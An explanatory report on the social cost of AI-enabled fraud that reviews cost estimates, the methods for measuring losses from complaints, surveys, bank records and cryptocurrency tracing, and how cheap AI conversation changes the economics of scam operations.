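# The Social Cost of AI-Enabled Fraud and the Measured Returns to Fighting It

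## What the social cost of fraud consists of

Fraud is the crime of taking money or property by deliberate deception. Much of it now reaches victims through phones, email, social networks and payment apps. In the last few years, criminals have gained cheap tools that write fluent text in almost any language, copy a voice from a short recording and put one person's face on another in a video. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which criminals use AI to find, contact, persuade or impersonate someone, or to forge evidence.

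The social cost of fraud is what society as a whole loses because fraud exists, whoever bears the loss. Governments, banks and technology companies need an estimate of it to decide how much to spend on prevention. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) surveyed 27 estimates of the damage from cybercrime, which includes online fraud, in a literature where estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Part of that spread comes from poor data and part from people counting different things, so anyone making an estimate must first decide what to include.

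### One fraud and what it costs

Suppose a man gets a phone call in his daughter's voice, saying there has been a car accident and she needs £1,000 for a lawyer straight away. Criminals cloned the voice from videos she had posted online. He uses his banking app to send the money to the account of a money mule, a person who lets criminals pass stolen money through their account, and within minutes the criminals have moved it on. This is authorized push payment (APP) fraud because he sent the money himself. If the criminals had broken into his account and taken the money without his consent, the fraud would be unauthorized.

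A man loses £1,000 to a phone scam. He also spends an afternoon on the phone to his bank, sleeps badly and takes two days off work. Bank staff record the case, try to trace the payment and perhaps refund him. The bank also pays for fraud-detection systems all year round, including the one that missed this payment. A police officer may spend some hours on the case, and in rare instances prosecutors, a court and a prison become involved. Other customers face higher charges, and the bank now delays or blocks some of their genuine payments. The people the criminals called that day who did not pay still lost time and were badly frightened.

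*Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026), a report for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, estimates the cost of most of these items. The estimated average cost of a fraud against an individual in England and Wales was £2,884 in the year to March 2024.

| Item | Average cost per fraud | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | £1,008 | Direct loss |
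| Fear, anxiety and depression | £613 | Direct loss |
| Time off work and lower productivity | £355 | Direct loss |
| Health care and victim support | £280 | Direct loss |
| Banks' prevention work | £274 | Defense spending |
| Banks' handling of cases afterwards | £218 | Defense spending |
| Prosecution, courts, prison and probation | £77 | Defense spending |
| Police and other enforcement | £59 | Defense spending |

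The money taken is only 35% of the total social cost. The figure for distress is calculated by multiplying the chance that a victim suffers a given harm, the percentage by which it lowers their quality of life, how long it lasts as a fraction of a year, and the value of a year in full health, which the UK government sets at £70,000 in 2022 prices. The result is £613 per victim, the value of about three days in full health. This is an average across all victims, from those barely affected to those severely harmed. Cornwell and Watkins could put a value only on fear, anxiety and depression, so the true figure is probably higher.

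### Four quantities that people confuse

The terms in the right-hand column of the table have a political origin. In February 2011 the consultancy Detica, part of the defense company BAE, estimated in a report for the UK Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost the country £27bn a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Detica assigned £21bn of that to companies, mainly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the estimate. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence then asked a group of researchers to set out what they knew, could reasonably estimate and could only guess. Their answer, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), found no obvious foundation for the largest items in Detica's total and proposed a cleaner way of sorting costs.

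Anderson and colleagues define criminal revenue as the criminals' gross takings, without deducting business expenses such as the money mule's share of the £1,000. Direct loss is the money and time the victim loses, the distress they suffer, and knock-on costs such as those of an overdrawn account. It also includes health care, even though taxpayers pay for it, because the care results from one identifiable case.

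Indirect costs are harder to see because they arise from the existence of fraud, and nobody can trace them to a particular victim. When the University of Cambridge announced the 2012 study, co-author Richard Clayton gave the example of a card-fraud victim who loses trust in online banking, so the bank has to keep its cheque-clearing system running and pass on the expense. In a 2010 survey, 14% of UK consumers said that security worries kept them from buying online. Most of these shoppers bought the goods in a store instead, so Anderson and colleagues counted only the benefit of easier searching that they gave up, which they estimated at about $700m a year for the UK. The Home Office average does not include indirect costs of this kind.

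Defense spending covers prevention, detection, policing and the recovery of money, plus the inconvenience all this causes to honest users. The social cost is then:

social cost = direct loss + indirect cost + defense spending

The total excludes criminal revenue because direct losses already include that money. Criminal revenue is still worth measuring because it is usually much smaller than the harm fraud causes.

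Later researchers have divided the costs differently. The Home Office groups them by whether they arise in anticipation of fraud, as a consequence of it or in response to it. Lukosiute and colleagues separate the cost of cleaning up after an incident from defense spending, and they leave out indirect costs because the available methods rely too heavily on judgment. Their total of roughly $500bn a year worldwide is therefore less than a full social cost in the 2012 sense, and comparing it with a figure that includes indirect costs requires adjusting one of them.

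### Stolen money and refunds

The first line of the table counts the man's £1,000 as a loss, although the criminals now have the money and somebody will spend it. Cost-benefit analysis normally ignores such transfers, in which money moves from one party to another without being used up. Smith (2008), in a University of Bristol teaching example on theft, explains that government nonetheless counts stolen property as a loss because the transfer is illegal. This is a moral decision about whose gains matter, and a reasonable one, since few people would want the thief's gain to cancel the victim's loss.

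There are also economic reasons for counting at least part of the stolen money as a social cost. The people who run the calls, build the fake websites and launder the proceeds could be producing something useful, and the more of the takings that go into such effort, the less of the theft is a pure transfer. Money that goes to criminals abroad is also a loss to the victim's country, though this argument doesn't apply to a worldwide estimate. Removing the stolen money lowers the Home Office average from £2,884 to £1,876 per fraud. An estimate should therefore show the money taken separately, so that readers who disagree with counting it can subtract it.

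Refunds can lead to double counting. If the bank repays the man, the £1,000 loss moves to the bank, and from there to its shareholders and customers, but society's loss stays the same. Adding the victim's loss to the bank's refund would count a £1,000 theft as a £2,000 cost, so Cornwell and Watkins leave reimbursement out. They treat insurance the same way. Businesses in England and Wales spent about £5.8bn on policies that cover fraud, but the cost estimate includes only the roughly £495m that insurers spent on administration.

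If the bank recovers the payment by freezing the mule's account in time and returns it to the victim, the criminals never get the money, so both criminal revenue and direct loss fall. A refund can also reduce the social cost a little by sparing the victim an unpaid bill or some of the distress, which Anderson and colleagues thought was worst when banks disbelieved their customers.

### The cost per citizen in 2012 and 2019

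Anderson and colleagues divided online crime by how much the internet had changed it. Traditional crimes, such as tax and welfare fraud, are old offenses that count as online only because the paperwork has moved there. Transitional crimes, mainly payment card fraud, existed before the internet but now work quite differently. New crimes exist because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software that shows false warnings until the computer's owner pays. The researchers treated shared criminal infrastructure separately to avoid counting it once for every crime that uses it. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise seven years later.

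| Cost per citizen per year | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional crimes | Low hundreds of dollars | Low hundreds of dollars |
| Transitional crimes | A few dollars, or a few tens | Tens of dollars |
| New crimes | Tens of cents | Tens of cents |
| Defense against criminal infrastructure | Tens of dollars | Tens of dollars |

The entries are deliberately rough. In 2012 the researchers thought they had little more than the right order of magnitude, and they refused to print totals for fear that people would quote them without the caveats. The two 2012 values for transitional crimes come from the paper's abstract and its conclusion, which disagree, probably because they differ in scope. Card fraud in the paper comes to $463m for the UK, or about $7 a head, and adding the $2.3bn that the researchers assigned to lost confidence among shoppers and merchants brings it to about $44. The defense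 figures also vary. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton 2019), a talk on the results, put defense at about $100 a person, whereas the UK infrastructure costs in the 2012 paper add up to closer to $20.

The pattern held while smartphones displaced the PC and payment fraud more than doubled in value, because total payments grew slightly faster. By then, about half of all property crime had moved online. The table also shows that scope matters, since traditional fraud against the state is larger than everything else in it. Cornwell and Watkins exclude fraud against the public sector. The UK's National Audit Office puts fraud and error there at £55bn to £81bn a year combined, several times the Home Office total for individuals and businesses.

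### Spam, and the case for catching criminals

The best-known example in the 2012 study is a botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners around $2.7m, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on spam prevention.

The $2.7m figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from Krebs on Security (2012), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, who drew on a leaked database from an online pharmacy program that paid spammers commission. One spammer and his associates earned the money over three years, so the figure overstates a single year's income from that program. It also omits what he earned after he moved to a competitor. Better estimates still support the broad point. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20bn a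 year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200m worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

Anderson and colleagues concluded from such ratios that society should spend less on protection against computer crime, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and "an awful lot more" on catching and punishing criminals. They noted that a few gangs were behind many incidents, and that the UK was spending about $170m a year on antivirus software and $15m on policing cybercrime. The 2019 team reached the same conclusion.

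The ratios alone don't establish that money does more good in policing than in prevention. By the researchers' own rule, a government should keep adding to collective defense as long as each extra pound cuts direct and indirect losses by at least a pound. Applying that rule requires an estimate of what the next pound would achieve, which a 100 to 1 ratio of totals doesn't provide. Spammers may earn little because filters stop nearly everything they send, and Rao and Reiley say that spam would cost much more without private spending on anti-spam technology. The losses that would occur with no prevention are unknown, as Cornwell and Watkins admit for fraud generally. Comparing policing with prevention therefore requires evidence on what police operations have achieved.

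### The main types of fraud and what AI adds

Criminals use AI differently depending on how a fraud works, especially how much persuasion it needs. In investment fraud, the victim puts money into a fake scheme, often through a trading website that shows invented profits. Criminals use AI to make fake video endorsements by well-known people, and chat software can keep many prospects in conversation at once. Romance fraud takes weeks or months of affectionate messages before the first request for money, so labor is the main expense, and automated writing and translation reduce it. Live face-swapping also makes the standard advice to insist on a video call less reliable.

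In impersonation fraud, callers pose as a bank, the police, a tax office or, as in the case above, a relative, and AI provides the voice. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute (UNICRI), emphasizes that generative AI and deepfakes make it cheap for fraudsters to enter new countries with impersonations that are credible in the local language and culture.

Business email compromise is impersonation aimed at firms. Criminals send a supplier's invoice with a changed account number, or write as the chief executive to demand an urgent transfer. AI can copy a manager's writing style, or the manager's face and voice on a call. According to Clayton, losses reported to the FBI's complaint center rose from $226m in 2014 to $1,298m in 2018. Such tools were not yet common then, so a rising trend does not prove that AI contributed.

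In purchase fraud the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and AI makes it easier to produce convincing shops, product photographs and reviews. Card fraud is mostly unauthorized and needs the least persuasion. AI helps with the messages that trick people into revealing their card details, and with forged documents that get past identity checks. Banks have strong automated defenses against unauthorized fraud, and in 2025 they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way, according to the trade body UK Finance (2026). This gives criminals a reason to deceive the customer instead, and voice cloning and fluent text are most useful for that.

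These are all mechanisms, not measurements of extra losses. The cloned-voice call is AI-enabled fraud by definition, but the £1,000 loss is attributable to AI only if the man would have kept his money had the criminals lacked AI. He might not have, since similar scams worked without voice cloning. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues described the "stranded traveller" scam, in which criminals took over someone's email account and wrote to the owner's friends about a mugging in London and an unpaid hotel bill. This scam used only written messages and took in perhaps $10m a year.

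## Estimating direct losses when most victims do not report

To get from the cost of one fraud to the money a whole country loses, an estimator needs three numbers for each type of fraud:

direct loss = population × share victimized in a year × average loss per victim, summed over fraud types

The polling company Gallup applied this formula to American adults in *United States of Scams* (2026). It asked 5,173 people whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money in 2025. Of these, 5.8% said yes, and their average loss was $4,371. Across the country's 267.2 million adults, that comes to about $68bn in losses.

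Census figures give a good estimate of the population, but the share victimized depends heavily on the definition. In Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025), 73% of US adults had experienced an online scam or attack, a much broader category than losing money to a scam in a single year. Combining Pew's share with Gallup's average loss would give about $850bn, which is meaningless because the two figures describe different people.

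Estimating losses separately for each type of fraud before adding them up matters because the typical loss varies so much. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI averaged about $118,000 each in 2025, whereas most fake-shop victims lose far less. The reporting rate for one will be badly wrong for the other.

Estimators get the share victimized and the average loss from complaints, bank records, victimization surveys or traced cryptocurrency payments.

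### Complaints

The best-known complaint figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from individuals and firms, mostly in the United States. Reported losses totalled $20.877bn in 2025, up 26% on the year before. Cyber-enabled fraud made up $17.7bn of that, or 85%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The rest came from crimes such as ransomware and data breaches. The FBI tagged $893m of the total as involving AI.

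The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a separate database of consumer reports called Consumer Sentinel. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, an FTC official told Congress that consumers reported losing $15.9bn to fraud in 2025. Sentinel includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

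Both totals are too low because most victims never complain to a federal agency. In Gallup's survey, only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among people whose household did not report a scam anywhere, 75% said the victim had not expected a report to help recover the money, and 58% cited uncertainty about where to report.

Victims who lose large sums are much more likely to complain, which raises the average loss per complaint. The FBI received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and reported losses averaged about $39,000 per complaint. The victims Gallup surveyed lost $4,371 on average, with a median loss of $500.

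Reported losses can also be too high. Nobody checks most of the amounts, and the FBI's total may include money that victims later got back. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the FBI's recovery team freezes or recovers roughly 70% of the money in certain domestic cases of business email compromise, though these are a small subset. Growth in complaints is also a poor guide to growth in fraud. When the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, reports rose substantially, which could happen without any change in the amount of fraud.

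### From complaints to totals

The usual way to correct for missing complaints is to divide by the reporting rate. *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, takes a 14% reporting rate from a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency. It therefore multiplies the FBI's total of $20.877bn by 7.1 to get $148.2bn. Applying the same multiplier to cyber-enabled fraud alone raises $17.69bn to $125.6bn, which is the relevant figure for fraud.

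The 14% figure is the share of victims who report, but scaling up reported losses requires the share of lost dollars that is reported. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 victims lose $500 each and the other 100 lose $20,000 each, for a total of $2.45m. If 10% of the small losers and half of the large losers complain, there are 140 complainants, or 14% of victims, but they report $1.045m, or 43% of the money. Dividing $1.045m by 14% gives about $7.5m, three times the true total.

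The Consumer Federation calls its multiplier conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%. Those rates would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25, which would raise the FBI's 2025 total to between $418bn and $522bn. Such low rates come from surveys of mass-market fraud, in which the typical loss is small (the median was $100 in the FTC's 2017 survey).

Reporting rates also differ according to who receives the report:

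| Who the victim told | Reporting rate | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A government body or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | FTC surveys of mass-market fraud |
| Consumer Sentinel | 2.0% for average losses under $1,000, 6.7% above | Customer records from nine FTC cases |
| FTC or federal law enforcement | 3% for losses under $125, 11% up to $1,999, 20% from $2,000 | Gallup, for 2025 |
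| Law enforcement | 14% | Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 |
| A bank or other financial institution | 55% | Gallup, for 2025 |

The FTC gives a range instead of a single multiplier. Its economist Devesh Raval had matched the customer records of companies in nine of the agency's fraud cases to its complaint database. This is better evidence than asking people whether they complained, since it doesn't depend on memory. The 2.0% and 6.7% rates in the table come from his work.

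The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) applies these rates to the losses that consumers of all ages reported for 2024, which included $154m in losses under $1,000 and $12.6bn in larger ones. Dividing the small losses by 2.0% and the rest by 6.7% gives an estimated total of $195.9bn, of which adults aged 60 and over lost $81.5bn.

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size account for 93% of the dollars in the database. For these the 6.7% is a guess. The FTC therefore made a second calculation, in which it assumed that every victim who lost $10,000 or more had filed a report:

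- Losses under $1,000: $154m ÷ 2.0% = $7.7bn
- Losses from $1,000 to $10,000: $791m ÷ 6.7% = $11.8bn
- Losses of $10,000 or more: $11.8bn, with no adjustment

The total is $31.3bn for all ages and $10.1bn for older adults. The FTC's whole sixfold range for all ages comes from one unknown, the share of large losses that victims report. Putting other values into the same calculation shows how quickly the answer moves:

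| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | US losses in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% (FTC, upper) | $196bn |
| 10% | $138bn |
| 20% | $79bn |
| 50% | $43bn |
| 100% (FTC, lower) | $31bn |

The true share of large losses that victims report is very unlikely to be 100%. Annual survey results in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) imply that around 1.4 million adults lost $9,000 or more to fraud other than credit card fraud, while the FBI received only 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud of any size. Gallup's 20% reporting rate for losses of $2,000 or more suggests a share near the middle of the table. The rate for losses above $10,000 is probably higher, since reporting rises with the amount lost. But Gallup's sample included only 59 cases of federal reporting, so this evidence is weak.

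The upper figure is often cited without the lower one. The Aspen Institute (2025), for example, gives the FTC's estimate as $196bn a year without mentioning that the agency's data also support a figure of $31bn.

### Bank records

Banks record how much left an account and when, so their loss figures aren't distorted by victims' bad memory or exaggeration. They also hear about far more cases than the police do. If 55% of victims tell their bank, the banks' total has to be multiplied by about 1.8 to account for those who don't, compared with the Consumer Federation's multiplier of 7.1. A smaller multiplier leaves less room for error. British banks pool their records through UK Finance, so British totals depend less than American ones on a guess about the reporting rate.

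The records still leave out victims who are too ashamed to call or don't yet know that their investment is fake, as well as payments that never touch a bank account. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 9% of people who had experienced fraud other than credit card fraud said it involved cryptocurrency, 7% prepaid, gift or benefit cards, and 6% cash. A victim may also move savings from a bank to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and pay the criminals from there, which looks to the bank like a customer moving their own money.

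Bank records can overstate losses too, because some customers dispute payments they actually made. The best check is to compare bank records with a survey that covers the same country, year and type of fraud. If the survey total is much higher even after adjusting for victims who did not call their bank, either the bank records omit a payment channel or a few wrong answers inflate the survey total.

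### Victimization surveys

A victimization survey avoids the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people about their losses. The researcher adds up the losses people mention, divides by the number of respondents and multiplies by the population. In Gallup's survey each respondent represented about 52,000 adults, so if one person who lost $500 typed $50,000 by mistake, the national estimate would rise by $2.6bn.

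*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), explains why surveys of cybercrime losses are so unreliable. A small minority of victims bear most of the losses, so a sample that represents the population well can still represent the losses badly. Nobody verifies the answers either. The paper found that most surveys drew the bulk of their estimate from a few very large answers, sometimes only one or two. The researchers' slides compare using unverified answers to writing a program that calculates with user input without checking it, and they end with "no faith in any of these estimates".

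Reporting errors do not cancel out because a reported loss cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Suppose two people each lost $1,000. One leaves off a zero and writes $100, while the other adds one and writes $10,000. The average reported loss is then $5,050 instead of $1,000.

Mistaken answers from people who lost nothing that year can only raise the estimated total. If 5.8% of people were victims and 1% of everyone else wrongly remembers an old scam as having happened that year, the estimated number of victims rises by 16%.

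One respondent to the Federal Reserve's survey reported losing $5 million. The survey had nearly 13,000 respondents, as American Banker noted in *Fed survey*, so each represented about 20,000 adults on average. At that weight, this answer would add about $103bn to the national total, roughly as much as the Federal Reserve's whole published estimate of $100bn. The Federal Reserve left this person out of its tables on the size of losses, and the $100bn estimate must also leave the answer out or give it very little weight.

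Dropping such answers may be a mistake, because some people really do lose millions. Suppose one adult in 20,000 loses $1m to investment fraud each year, which is about 13,400 people and $13.4bn nationally. A survey of 5,000 adults has a 78% chance of including none of these victims and missing the whole $13.4bn. If it does include any, they will add at least $53bn to the national estimate, about four times the true loss.

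Gallup deals with uncertainty better than most by publishing a 95% confidence interval, which runs from $33bn to $114bn around its $68bn estimate. The interval is wide because the average loss is based on only about 300 victims. The total is also too low because Gallup asked each household only about its most costly scam. The losses include money that victims later got back, although two-thirds recovered nothing.

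The Federal Reserve's question was broader, covering unauthorized fraud such as stolen debit card details and leaving out only credit cards. Consumers said they had recovered $44bn of the $100bn, which left a net loss of $56bn. The Federal Reserve did not separate money taken back from the criminals, which reduces the direct loss, from refunds that banks paid from their own funds, which do not. The direct loss therefore lies between $56bn and $100bn.

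In a larger academic survey, Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020 about six crimes: goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, extortion, overpayment scams, advance-fee fraud, and card or bank fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues preferred it to other surveys of individuals because of its size and its plain-language descriptions of each crime. The share of adults victimized and the average loss for each crime together imply losses of about $49 per adult per year, or roughly $13bn for the country.

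That figure is out of date, and it covers only six crimes, not all fraud. Those crimes made up 30% of FBI complaints from individuals in 2019, but only 14% in 2024. They exclude investment fraud, which accounted for $8.6bn of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

### Traced cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain. Investigators start from addresses that victims or police have linked to a fraud, trace the money to the accounts where it collects, and add up what flowed in. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis and the researchers Griffin and Mei have produced estimates this way. The method doesn't rely on victims answering a survey, and the amounts are exact.

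Estimates from the ledger are uncertain because it doesn't show whose money is moving. They leave out addresses that nobody has linked to a crime, so totals are too low at first and tend to rise as investigators identify more addresses. Totals can also be too high, because adding up everything that enters a criminal's wallet assumes that all of it came from victims. Some may be the criminals' own money moving between their wallets, or the proceeds of other crimes. A careful study removes transfers between wallets that belong to the same group, and comparing the total with and without them shows how much the estimate depends on that step. The ledger also doesn't record which country a victim lives in, so national losses are hard to estimate.

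Traced payments cover only part of fraud, and scaling them up requires knowing how large that part is, which varies by source. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4bn of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total, according to the Consumer Federation of America. In the Federal Reserve's survey, it was involved in 9% of cases. These shares are not directly comparable because the first measures dollars lost by people who complained, while the second counts cases among people who may have lost little or never complained to anyone.

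Complaints are still a useful check. If traced payments from American victims came to less than the $11.4bn they reported to the FBI, the investigators would be missing addresses.

### What a review of 27 estimates found

Lukosiute and colleagues went through all these kinds of evidence for the world as a whole, and for cybercrime in general. They first tried the most obvious method, scaling up the FBI's total for 2024:

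$16.6bn × 10 × 3.8 = about $630bn

The factor of 10 comes from a former head of the complaint center, who said that complaints in 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of US victims. The factor of 3.8 is the size of the world economy relative to the American one. The 10 has the same flaw as the Consumer Federation's 7.1, since it treats a share of victims as a share of dollars lost. The 3.8 assumes that cybercrime losses are the same share of income in every country. If victims reported 90% of losses instead of 10%, the estimate would be about $70bn.

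Some of the largest estimates in circulation come from a 2018 report by RAND, a US research organization. Its three models give worldwide costs of $799bn, $10.1tn and $22.5tn. The lowest uses estimates of vulnerable assets at about 50 Dutch companies. The middle one treats all assets as exposed to attack, which RAND acknowledges includes assets such as cornfields. RAND produced the highest by taking about 900 incidents that were costly enough to be included in a commercial database, calculating the share of revenue each company lost, and applying those shares to whole industries.

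The RAND models set the share victimized in the basic formula to 100%. They measure exposure, which is what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded everywhere. Exposure can help an insurer plan for a disaster, but it does not estimate actual losses. If the highest figure were read as losses, it would mean that cybercrime consumed about 22% of the world's output.

Lukosiute and colleagues then used the sources they trusted most to estimate losses of $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100bn to $1tn.

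| Component | Amount per year | Evidence | Is it a fraud loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of individuals | $200bn | Breen's survey of US adults | Mostly, apart from extortion |
| Losses and clean-up costs of organizations | $200bn | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | Only a small part |
| Further security spending | $100bn | Market research firms | No, it is defense spending |

The $200bn business figure comes from a survey of computer security breaches, in which 43% of firms had a breach or attack and 16% of those suffered some harm. The worst incident cost harmed firms an average of £8,260, or about $726 when averaged across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, then scaled it up to all UK employers, the public sector and the world. The tripling is a judgment. Counting only the worst incident would give about $60bn worldwide, while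 assuming that all of the roughly 20 attacks a year were equally bad would give about $1.2tn. About $125bn of the $200bn is cleanup costs, and much of the rest comes from hacking and ransomware rather than deception.

The figure for individuals comes closest to measuring fraud, but it depends on what share of the total the six crimes cover. Lukosiute and colleagues' table gives that share as 14%, but they divide by an older figure, 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimated worldwide loss to individuals from about $200bn to about $440bn. Both percentages are shares of complaints, and the researchers acknowledge that shares of dollars would be more appropriate.

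About $200bn of the $500bn is mainly fraud against individuals, so the total is unsuitable as a figure for fraud. The $200bn was scaled up to the world from a US figure of about $54bn in 2024 prices.

### Three figures for the United States in 2025

No single source gives a reliable total for fraud losses in the United States, but together the sources narrow the range considerably. The figures below cover money taken from individuals and businesses, before any bank refunds.

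| Estimate | Individuals | Businesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $35bn | $3bn | about $40bn |
| Central | $80bn | $10bn | about $90bn |
| High | $170bn | $20bn | about $190bn |

The low figure starts from the FTC's assumption that victims report every loss of $10,000 or more, which gave $31.3bn for 2024. Reported losses rose by about $3bn in 2025, mainly because more people reported losing $100,000 or more, so the equivalent for 2025 is about $35bn. The lower end of Gallup's interval, $33bn, is almost the same. For businesses, the low figure includes only the $3bn in business email compromise losses that victims reported to the FBI. The low figure is close to a minimum, since the Federal Reserve's survey suggests that most people with large losses do not report them.

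The central estimate of $80bn for individuals fits three calculations reasonably well. Gallup's $68bn is too low in one respect, because it counts one scam per household and leaves out unauthorized fraud. The Federal Reserve's results put the direct loss between $56bn and $100bn. Applying the FTC's method to 2025 complaints, with a 20% reporting rate for large losses, gives about $94bn. The business estimate of $10bn assumes that a third of the money lost is reported to the FBI. Surveys suggest that firms report only 10% to 18% of cybercrimes, but they probably report the expensive ones more often.

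For individuals, the high figure assumes that victims report only 10% of large losses, which brings the FTC's calculation to about $170bn. That is well above the top of Gallup's interval, but a survey with 300 victims can easily miss the largest losses. Using the FTC's 6.7% for large losses would raise the figure to about $240bn. This is hard to believe, because the 6.7% comes from cases with average losses below $10,000, and Gallup found that reporting rises steeply with the amount lost. For businesses, the high figure applies the Consumer Federation's multiplier of 7.1 to business email compromise.

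All three figures leave out credit card fraud. It affected 16% of adults in 2025, and card issuers and merchants cover most of the losses. The figures also leave out fraud against the government, as well as victims' time and distress, which need to be valued separately.

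## How AI changes the costs and takings of a fraud operation

Loss estimates show how much victims pay, but not whether AI will make fraud grow. That depends on how profitable fraud is, so it helps to draw up the criminals' accounts:

profit = (contacts × conversion rate × average payment × share cashed out) − cost of contact, conversation and laundering

The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who end up paying. The share cashed out is the part of the payments that criminals move out of reach before a bank freezes or reverses them. Criminal revenue is the product of the four terms in brackets, so doubling any one of them doubles revenue. If one is close to zero, though, raising the others adds very little.

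| Term | What AI can change | What AI leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Fluent messages in any language, automatic research on targets | Spam filters, and platforms that close fake accounts |
| Conversion rate | Better text, voices and faces, and patient replies at any hour | The limited number of people who will ever pay |
| Average payment | Longer relationships, more convincing false proof | What the victim owns or can borrow |
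| Share cashed out | Forged papers for opening accounts | The need for an account to receive the money, and bank freezes |
| Cost of contact and conversation | Minutes or hours of labor become cents | The price of fake profiles and phone numbers |
| Cost of laundering | Little | Money mules' commissions |

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the fraud-prevention company Charm Security, sorted 102,054 American scam reports into 18 types. Some types reached many people, others defrauded a high share of the people they reached, and others took large sums from each victim.

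In frauds that need long conversations, most of the work is talking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds where crime syndicates run romance scams. Operators build trust over weeks of messages, then steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the routine work of finding and talking to people. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, laundering, technology and management. Equipment was cheap by comparison. A copy of a trading website cost a little over $200, and a social media profile set up with someone's identity papers cost $70 to $100. The 87% figure comes from a single division, so it is not an industry average.

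### Why scammers told implausible stories

Labor costs may explain why many email scammers mention Nigeria, even though many people already associated the country with scams. In an advance-fee scam, criminals promise a large sum and ask for a smaller payment first. On one website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley proposed that the implausible story saves the scammer work.

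Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to correspond with each person who replies. That labor is wasted on people who ask questions and back out before paying. A ridiculous email puts off nearly everyone who would back out later, so the few who answer are the most credulous.

In Herley's model, a share *d* of the population would pay if pursued, and each of these people brings a net gain *G*. Pursuing anyone else costs *C* and brings nothing. Pursuing everybody yields *d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C* per person on average, which is positive only if:

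*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who targets everyone needs each successful case to bring in 99 times what a failed one costs to break even. When payers are rarer than that, the scammer has to guess who they are, and trying to find more of them also brings in more false leads.

Herley calculated how many people a scammer should pursue to maximize profit if he gains nine times as much from a payer as he loses on a false lead, and can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, he pursues 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If one in a hundred would pay, he pursues only 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in payers therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold. Expensive conversation protects most of the people a scammer could deceive, because finding them costs more than they would pay.

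Herley's argument is a theory about incentives, and he had no data on scammers' costs or reply rates. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post with the same title as Herley's paper, objects that victims are not gullible in general and fall for stories that exploit a particular bias. If so, different stories would catch different people, and tailoring stories cheaply would be worth even more to criminals than Herley's model implies.

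### What happens when conversation becomes cheap

Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang can email people either a far-fetched story or a plausible one. The far-fetched story draws 100 replies, and 20 of those people pay. The plausible one draws 20,000 replies and 80 payments, because it attracts the same 20 people, 60 warier ones and many who back out. Each victim pays $1,000. Banks freeze half the money and mules keep 10% of the rest, so the gang keeps $450 per payment on average. A conversation costs $20 with a human operator and 25 cents with AI.

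| Story | Replies | Payments | Gang keeps | Profit with human operators | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 20 | $9,000 | $7,000 | $8,975 |
| Plausible | 20,000 | 80 | $36,000 | −$364,000 | $31,000 |

With human operators, conversation pays for itself only if at least 4.4% of the people who reply end up paying ($20 ÷ $450). With AI, the threshold is about 0.06%, or one person in 1,800. Replacing the operators with AI while keeping the old story adds less than $2,000 to profit. Most of the gain comes from changing the story, which makes it profitable to pursue warier people. The number of victims quadruples, and the number of people who spend time talking to a scammer rises from 100 to 20,000.

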